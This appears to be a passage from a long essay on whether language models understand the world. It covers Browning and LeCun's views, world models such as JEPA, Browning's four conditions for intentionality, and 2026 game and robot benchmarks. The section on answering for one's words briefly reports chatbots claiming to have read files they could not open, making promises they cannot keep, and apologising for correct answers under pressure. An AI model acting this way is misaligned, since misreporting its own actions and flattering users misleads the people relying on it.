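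LeCun's forecast runs until 2028, and at the end of 2026 it looks likely to fail. Autoregressive models are still the leading systems and do far more than they did when he made it. He has some room to argue, since he says that systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". But their makers have added to the autoregressive model rather than abandoned it. In July 2026 he was still calling LLMs a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

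By then he had left Meta to start AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), where he is executive chairman. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that the company had $1.03 billion in funding and that preprints from his circle in late May had found current models still brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, who helped create V-JEPA 2, said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine with partners. So far, the case for LeCun's approach rests on research results rather than a product that can be compared with an LLM.

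### What the two men share

Browning and LeCun set out their shared views in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, published in June 2022, two months before their essay on language. They argue against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, who held that engineers must build in the machinery for reasoning with symbols, as in algebra or logic. Browning and LeCun favour the view that a network can learn such reasoning from examples, and they think humans probably did something similar. On this account, our ancestors first had general abilities to learn, predict and respond skilfully, and later invented words, maps and numerals to coordinate what they did together.

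Browning and LeCun describe an "intuitive world-model" that comes before symbols, is acquired through experience and supplies the central features of common sense. They expect networks to reason better as they learn from more kinds of data, get a more useful "predictive world model" and gain more working memory for simulating outcomes. This helps explain why they could defend neural networks in June and attack language-only training in August, since they objected to the training data and not to learning.

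They also warned against mistaking surmountable problems for fundamental limits, since critics had repeatedly and wrongly predicted that deep learning would fail. LeCun's forecast about autoregressive models is much the same kind of prediction. He would presumably reply that it concerns one way of using neural networks rather than all of them.

### Browning and JEPA

Browning doesn't appear to have endorsed JEPA. He never mentions it on the AITEC podcast, even when discussing world models and his time in LeCun's lab, and none of his paper titles on PhilPeople include it. The June 2022 essay calls for a predictive world model without saying how to build one. LeCun alone wrote the paper proposing JEPA, which is dated 27 June 2022, eleven days after the essay came out.

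Browning comes closest to LeCun's technical position in his 2024 paper on fine-tuning. There he argues that autoregressive models will always produce some inappropriate content, because predicting the next word is incompatible with reliably saying the right thing. This objection to LLMs is compatible with many alternatives to them.

Browning and LeCun also want world models for different purposes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models for understanding the present situation from models for predicting future ones, and places LeCun's programme in the second group. Browning wants prediction too, but his larger question is whether a system's words are about anything. He thinks a speaker needs some grasp of a world that exists independently of what anyone says and makes sentences true or false. V-JEPA 2's robot results don't answer that question, because a system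 can plan a robot arm's movements well without saying anything. Assran and colleagues did connect the video encoder to a language model, which then answered questions about videos very well for its size. That combination is closer to what Browning is asking about.

Learning from video, without a body, would give a system sensory grounding, which is all that Browning called for in the title of his 2023 talk. It would also give the system some intuitive physics, because anything that predicts video well must have learned regularities in how things move. The harder requirement is planning for situations that haven't occurred, which means knowing what would happen if one acted differently. V-JEPA 2 needed the robot recordings for that, though only about one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. People had chosen the movements in those recordings. So a system can learn simple reaching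 and grasping mostly by watching, but it still needs some data from a body that acts.

Browning's demand for a tidy model is harder to assess. Probing can show that V-JEPA 2 contains information about motion, just as it found the board state in Othello-GPT. It can't by itself show whether the system represents objects and space separately or relies on a bag of visual heuristics. If Browning finds the Othello result unconvincing for that reason, he should ask the same question about JEPA.

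### Whether a world model is enough

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a good world model wouldn't amount to human-like understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They illustrate their argument with Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which spring back up after falling. You set out 641 dominoes as the input and tip the first one, and the chains test whether 641 has any divisors. One domino in the "divisor" path never falls. A model that tracks every domino can report that its neighbours never fell either, but someone who understands the machine will explain that it stays up because 641 is prime.

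Their second case comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that checking each step of a proof is different from seeing why the steps come in that order. The third is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone can picture the jumps perfectly and still not know that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that understanding a theory requires knowing what problem it was meant to solve.

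A reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper found this circular, complaining that world models fall short of understanding because the definition doesn't let them contain abstract ideas such as primality. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a world model can contain anything, no failure could count against the theory that world models explain understanding. That is a fair worry about a vague theory, but LeCun's version isn't quite so vague. He wants systems to discover whichever abstractions make prediction easier, and knowing that 641 is prime lets a system predict that domino's behaviour with far less computation than tracking all the others. The domino case therefore seems to suit his programme. Bohr's atom is more difficult for him, because knowing why someone proposed a theory doesn't obviously improve predictions about electrons.

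Browning can accept their conclusion. He treats a world model as one of several things a speaker needs to know what it is talking about, alongside logic, rationality and a lasting self.

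## Whether multimodal models changed Browning's view

Browning and LeCun's 2022 argument concerned systems trained on language alone, but most leading models now take in photographs, recordings and video as well as text. The argument doesn't strictly cover these models, which leaves open whether they have what text-only systems lacked and whether Browning thinks they do.

### How a model takes in an image

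A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and does all its work on those lists. In most multimodal models, software cuts a picture into small square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside the words of the user's question. By training on pictures paired with text, the model learns which patterns in the patches go with which words. Video usually reaches the model as a series of still frames, often with gaps between them.

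Whether this counts as perception depends on what perception requires. Chalmers separates three things that normally go together when a person sees something: an input from outside, an experience, and a picture-like representation. Both a photograph and a typed sentence give a model an input from outside. Image files are strings of digits, and nobody knows whether a model experiences anything. Chalmers finds it puzzling that a model could get concepts from an image that it couldn't get from the same image written out as text, since the processing is so similar. He tentatively suggests that a text-only model reading such a transcription is already doing a sort of sensing.

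If he is right, there is no sharp distinction between the systems Browning and LeCun criticised and the ones people use now. In practice, though, people write captions rather than transcribing every pixel. A caption might mention a cup and a table but not how far the cup is from the edge, which matters if someone bumps the table. Images can therefore supply some of what Browning and LeCun said in their 2022 essay was missing from text, whether or not we call this perception.

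### Four conditions for knowing what one is talking about

Browning's most recent account is in *Intentionality All-Stars Redux*, the first chapter of *Communicating with AI* (2026), edited by Herman Cappelen and Rachel Sterken. He explained it on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast in spring 2026. He takes up Kant's question of how our thoughts can be about a world that exists independently of us. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The title comes from Haugeland, who assigned theories of intentionality to positions on a baseball field. Browning adapts the scheme into four conditions that a speaker must meet.

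The first is formal competence, or a command of logical structure. To understand "the red box is on the blue cube", a system has to attach red to the box and blue to the cube, and recognize that the box is on top. Browning says that early language models almost always reversed a story in which a man bites a dog, because dogs bite men much more often in text. He leaves open whether people pick up logic by learning to talk, and doesn't insist that a speaker have a built-in logical engine.

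Rationality, the second condition, means using true beliefs to pursue goals. Someone who wants to drive to the shop and has an empty tank should work out that they need petrol first. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Browning recommends checking whether clever behaviour still works when circumstances change. Desert ants seem clever when they find their way home by keeping track of their steps, but they walk past the nest if a scientist puts them on stilts.

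The third condition is a grasp of an objective world, under which Browning places world models. In one of his examples, someone pauses a video of billiard balls and asks where a ball will end up. Children usually get this right.

Finally, there must be a persisting self that answers for its claims. A chatbot may promise to remind you of something in a week without having any way to do it. If the reminder does arrive, Browning credits a programmer who added the feature. He also complains about models that say they have read an article when they can't open the file.

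Browning accepts that a creature can meet only some of these conditions. Animals can have what Haugeland called "ersatz" intentionality, which resembles the full kind but has gaps. Browning holds language models to all four conditions because they use language as well as people do, and we expect people who talk that well to meet all four.

Demanding more of models because they are capable seems a little unfair, since nobody demands more of a crow because it is good with pebbles. It also makes images much less important to Browning's argument than they were in 2022. Seeing might help a model predict where a billiard ball will go, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the model keeps its promises.

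### Answering for one's words

The last condition predates the podcast. In *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms* (March 2023), Browning and LeCun asked why people so seldom say the wrong thing when there are so many ways to do it. Much of social life follows loose scripts, such as the one for ordering in a restaurant, and people punish those who depart from them. A liar may lose friends, and most people feel ashamed when caught lying.

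Chatbots roughly follow the same norms, because they predict what people would say and because human raters reward acceptable answers. But Browning and LeCun argue that the norms don't bind chatbots, because a chatbot has no reputation to protect and gains nothing from honesty. It may apologise for a correct answer if the user says it is wrong.

Browning (2024) developed the point on his own in *Personhood and AI*, first published online in 2023. He argued that people who regard language models as persons are judging them by their cognitive sophistication. He preferred to count someone as a person if they are autonomous, respond to norms and can be blamed for what they do. By this standard, language models don't qualify because they are inconsistent and dishonest in ways for which nobody can hold them accountable. The 2026 account connects this with meaning, since an assertion commits the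 speaker to something and so requires a speaker who stays committed.

The Noema essay came out on March 7, 2023, a week before OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could take images as well as text. Browning therefore set the condition before the leading chatbots could process images, and didn't add it later to defend his view.

Still, it is the least convincing of the four. A person with severe amnesia can't be relied on to remind you of something next week, but may know what they are talking about this afternoon. Browning could answer that such a person still stands by their claims for the length of a conversation. A model with a long enough memory might do that too, leaving only the objection that it doesn't care about its reputation. Caring about one's reputation matters for trust, but it is harder to see why a model would have to care for its sentences to be about billiard balls.

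### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In its one-line summary of the 2022 essay, the Berggruen Institute wrote that a system trained on words and sentences alone "will never approximate human understanding". According to the essay itself, no amount of further training would change that. On the podcast, Browning described failures at planning and physical prediction and called them a sign that language isn't quite sufficient, "at least not without a lot of scale", by which he meant more than anyone has now.

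The 2022 argument was that text is the wrong sort of material, so more of it couldn't help, whereas the 2026 remark leaves open the possibility that enough of it might. If Browning meant the qualification seriously, he has given up the strongest part of the earlier argument. But he made it in passing and didn't develop it. The 2022 wording was also that of LeCun, who hasn't softened his position.

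His forecast has barely changed. Near the end of the conversation he describes himself as "pretty bearish" on language models, because scaling and adjusting them has brought only limited gains in logic, rationality and common sense, and no sign of a self. He still expects that some kind of machine will be able to have a mind.

Browning's only remark about video is that young children often can't solve a physics problem in words but do well when they see it, whereas language models do better with the word problem and "the video flummoxes them." He evidently counts models that accept video as language models. He doesn't discuss whether training on images weakens the 2022 argument, and this omission doesn't show whether he changed his mind.

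A model that had learned physics by watching things should do better with video than with words. If it does better with words, it may still be relying mostly on what it learned from text. A more mundane possibility is that the model has learned the physics but misses what happens between the frames.

### Negation and physical puzzles

Browning gives no scores for the failures he lists, so each claim has to be checked separately. He calls negation one of the models' weakest points. The sentences "he is alive" and "he is not alive" differ by one word but describe very different situations. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who tested methods that use a model's internal numbers to tell whether it represents a statement as true. Methods that worked on ordinary statements failed on negated ones.

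That result is weaker than it sounds on the podcast. The model may have no stable grasp of truth, or the methods may have been picking up something other than truth. Levinstein himself takes a more favourable view of these models than Browning does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what they write, and that the objection from sensory grounding fails. They are less sure that the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. This puts them fairly close to Browning, whose second condition requires that stability.

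For physical knowledge, Browning points to Anna Ivanova's collection of puzzles about everyday things. Her team's Elements of World Knowledge (2024) has 4,374 items across 11 areas. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, Ali turns left, and the model has to judge whether the piano is now to Ali's right or left. All 20 open models in the original study did worse than people. This supports Browning's claims about language models of that time, but the largest one tested had 70 billion parameters, and several generations have appeared since.

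The best evidence for his remark about video is IntPhys 2, a test that researchers at Meta released in mid-2025. It uses physically possible scenes and near-identical impossible ones, such as a scene where an object disappears while hidden behind something. Most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost perfect. Even infants begin to notice such impossibilities in their first year. The results are more than a year old, so they are better evidence about the models Browning had been reading about than about the best ones at the end of 2026.

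### Unfamiliar games

Browning's claim that language models are bad at games has held up least well. Julian Togelius's lab at New York University tests the models on video games, and Browning says Togelius is deeply disappointed with them. Browning's larger complaint is about generality. DeepMind trained versions of one system to play chess, Go and other games superbly, but each version could play only the game it had trained on. Language models were supposed to be general, but he says they fail even at simple games.

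Later in 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a result that is hard to fit with this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games, which people can solve in full. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

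GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write between turns. It reached 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. In a run with that software, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. So one model could learn many unfamiliar games with less trial and error than most people needed.

Its notes are also relevant to Browning's first condition. In one game, the model recorded where it was, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. In another, it listed which coloured mechanisms to extend or shorten, and in what order. Attaching the right length to the right mechanism is the same kind of task as attaching red to the box. The notes make it hard to argue that such models can't keep track of objects and their properties, though they don't prove that the model can handle every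 sentence containing "not".

Browning could reply that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that players can take as long as they like, so success doesn't show that a model could cope with a fast video game, let alone a kitchen. ARC Prize itself warns that the test doesn't capture the open-endedness of the real world. He could also point out that the score depended heavily on software that preserved the model's reasoning. On the podcast, he was unwilling to credit a model with keeping a promise when a programmer had supplied the reminder system. But people use notebooks too, and the software didn't tell the model the rules of any game.

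### Controlling a robot

Robots are a better test of the 2022 essay's contrast between talking about a thing and dealing with it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models could control several robot bodies, most of them in simulation. With a robot arm, the models received camera images and force readings after every movement, and completed tasks such as putting a plate on a stove between 0% and 5.5% of the time. No model got a humanoid robot up from the floor.

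The models did much better when they could direct a separate network already able to move the robot. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. Models still had trouble when they needed a stable memory of where things were. In the hardest control tests, the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated each command. Controlling the legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and a model could produce one only every few seconds.

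People don't consciously set the force in each joint when they stand up, and a person who had to would probably fall over too. This failure may therefore be weaker evidence than it first seems for the gap between talking and doing that Browning and LeCun described. The tests with a trained controller are closer to how people act, because the model decides where to go and the controller handles the balance. The models' poor spatial memory is a more serious problem, since remembering where the door was is part of understanding a room.

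Later in 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a research preview of another test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks after some practice. Its scores can't be compared directly with the 5.5% for the robot arm because the tasks and controls differ. Berman and colleagues found that the choice of controls matters as much as the choice of model.

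A model that succeeds at such tasks has knowledge useful for more than conversation, because it has to choose actions that work in a simulated physical world. How close it comes to human understanding depends partly on how well a person would do operating the same robot.

Success at these tasks couldn't refute the 2022 claim about text-only training, though, because the models practise the tasks and the leading ones also train on images. Browning and LeCun would expect both to help. To decide between them and their critics, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar models on the same physical tasks, one trained only on text and the other on images too. Steering a robot well also doesn't show that a model stands by what it says, so the test doesn't address Browning's fourth condition.

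### What images add, and what they leave out

Chalmers describes a roughly similar comparison, but on written tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input on law school exams and other standardised tests, and the scores were usually the same or very close. Where the version with images did better, Chalmers suspects that the training pictures contained useful facts that the text lacked. He argues that a powerful text-only model with all the same information in written form should answer questions just as well. In his slides for the 2023 debate at New York University, he took this as some evidence against the idea that thinking depends on sensing.

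This is good evidence that images hardly matter for passing exams, but it is much weaker evidence against Browning's view. He and LeCun had already argued, in their paper on the Winograd test, that tests conducted in language reveal little about common sense. A law exam doesn't test physical skills such as catching a falling cup, so there was no reason to expect training on images to improve the score. The model also dates from 2023, when image training was fairly new.

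Other critics think images are far too little. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, summarises a paper in *Neuron* by the neuroscientist Akila Kadambi and colleagues, who argue that multimodal models lack "internal embodiment". By this they mean the signals that a brain uses to track its body's state, including its position and needs, and that shape how a person acts. When a dinner guest asks where the salt is, you understand the words, but you also guess what the guest wants, judge where your hand is and plan the reach.

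One of their examples is a cluster of moving dots that people immediately recognise as someone walking, but that models may take for a constellation. Kadambi attributes this to AI systems not experiencing the world. That may be right, but the dots do look like a constellation in a single still frame, and the walker appears only when they move. A model that receives widely spaced frames could fail simply because it misses the motion. Supporting Kadambi's explanation would require showing that models still fail when they receive the full motion.

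Kadambi and her colleagues propose giving AI systems internal states that serve some of the same functions as human biology, though they don't think engineers need to copy that biology. A system would then have something to lose by acting rashly and reason to hold back when it is unsure. Browning and LeCun similarly complained that chatbots have nothing at stake in a conversation, although they meant social stakes.

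On the podcast, Browning says that a rat counts as a persisting self, in a loose sense, because it keeps the same body and learns from its experiences. He grants that a language model persists in a similarly loose sense, because it retains what it learned in training. But he doesn't find in it an agent that recognises yesterday's commitments as its own and acts on them. He doesn't say that only a creature with a body could do that.
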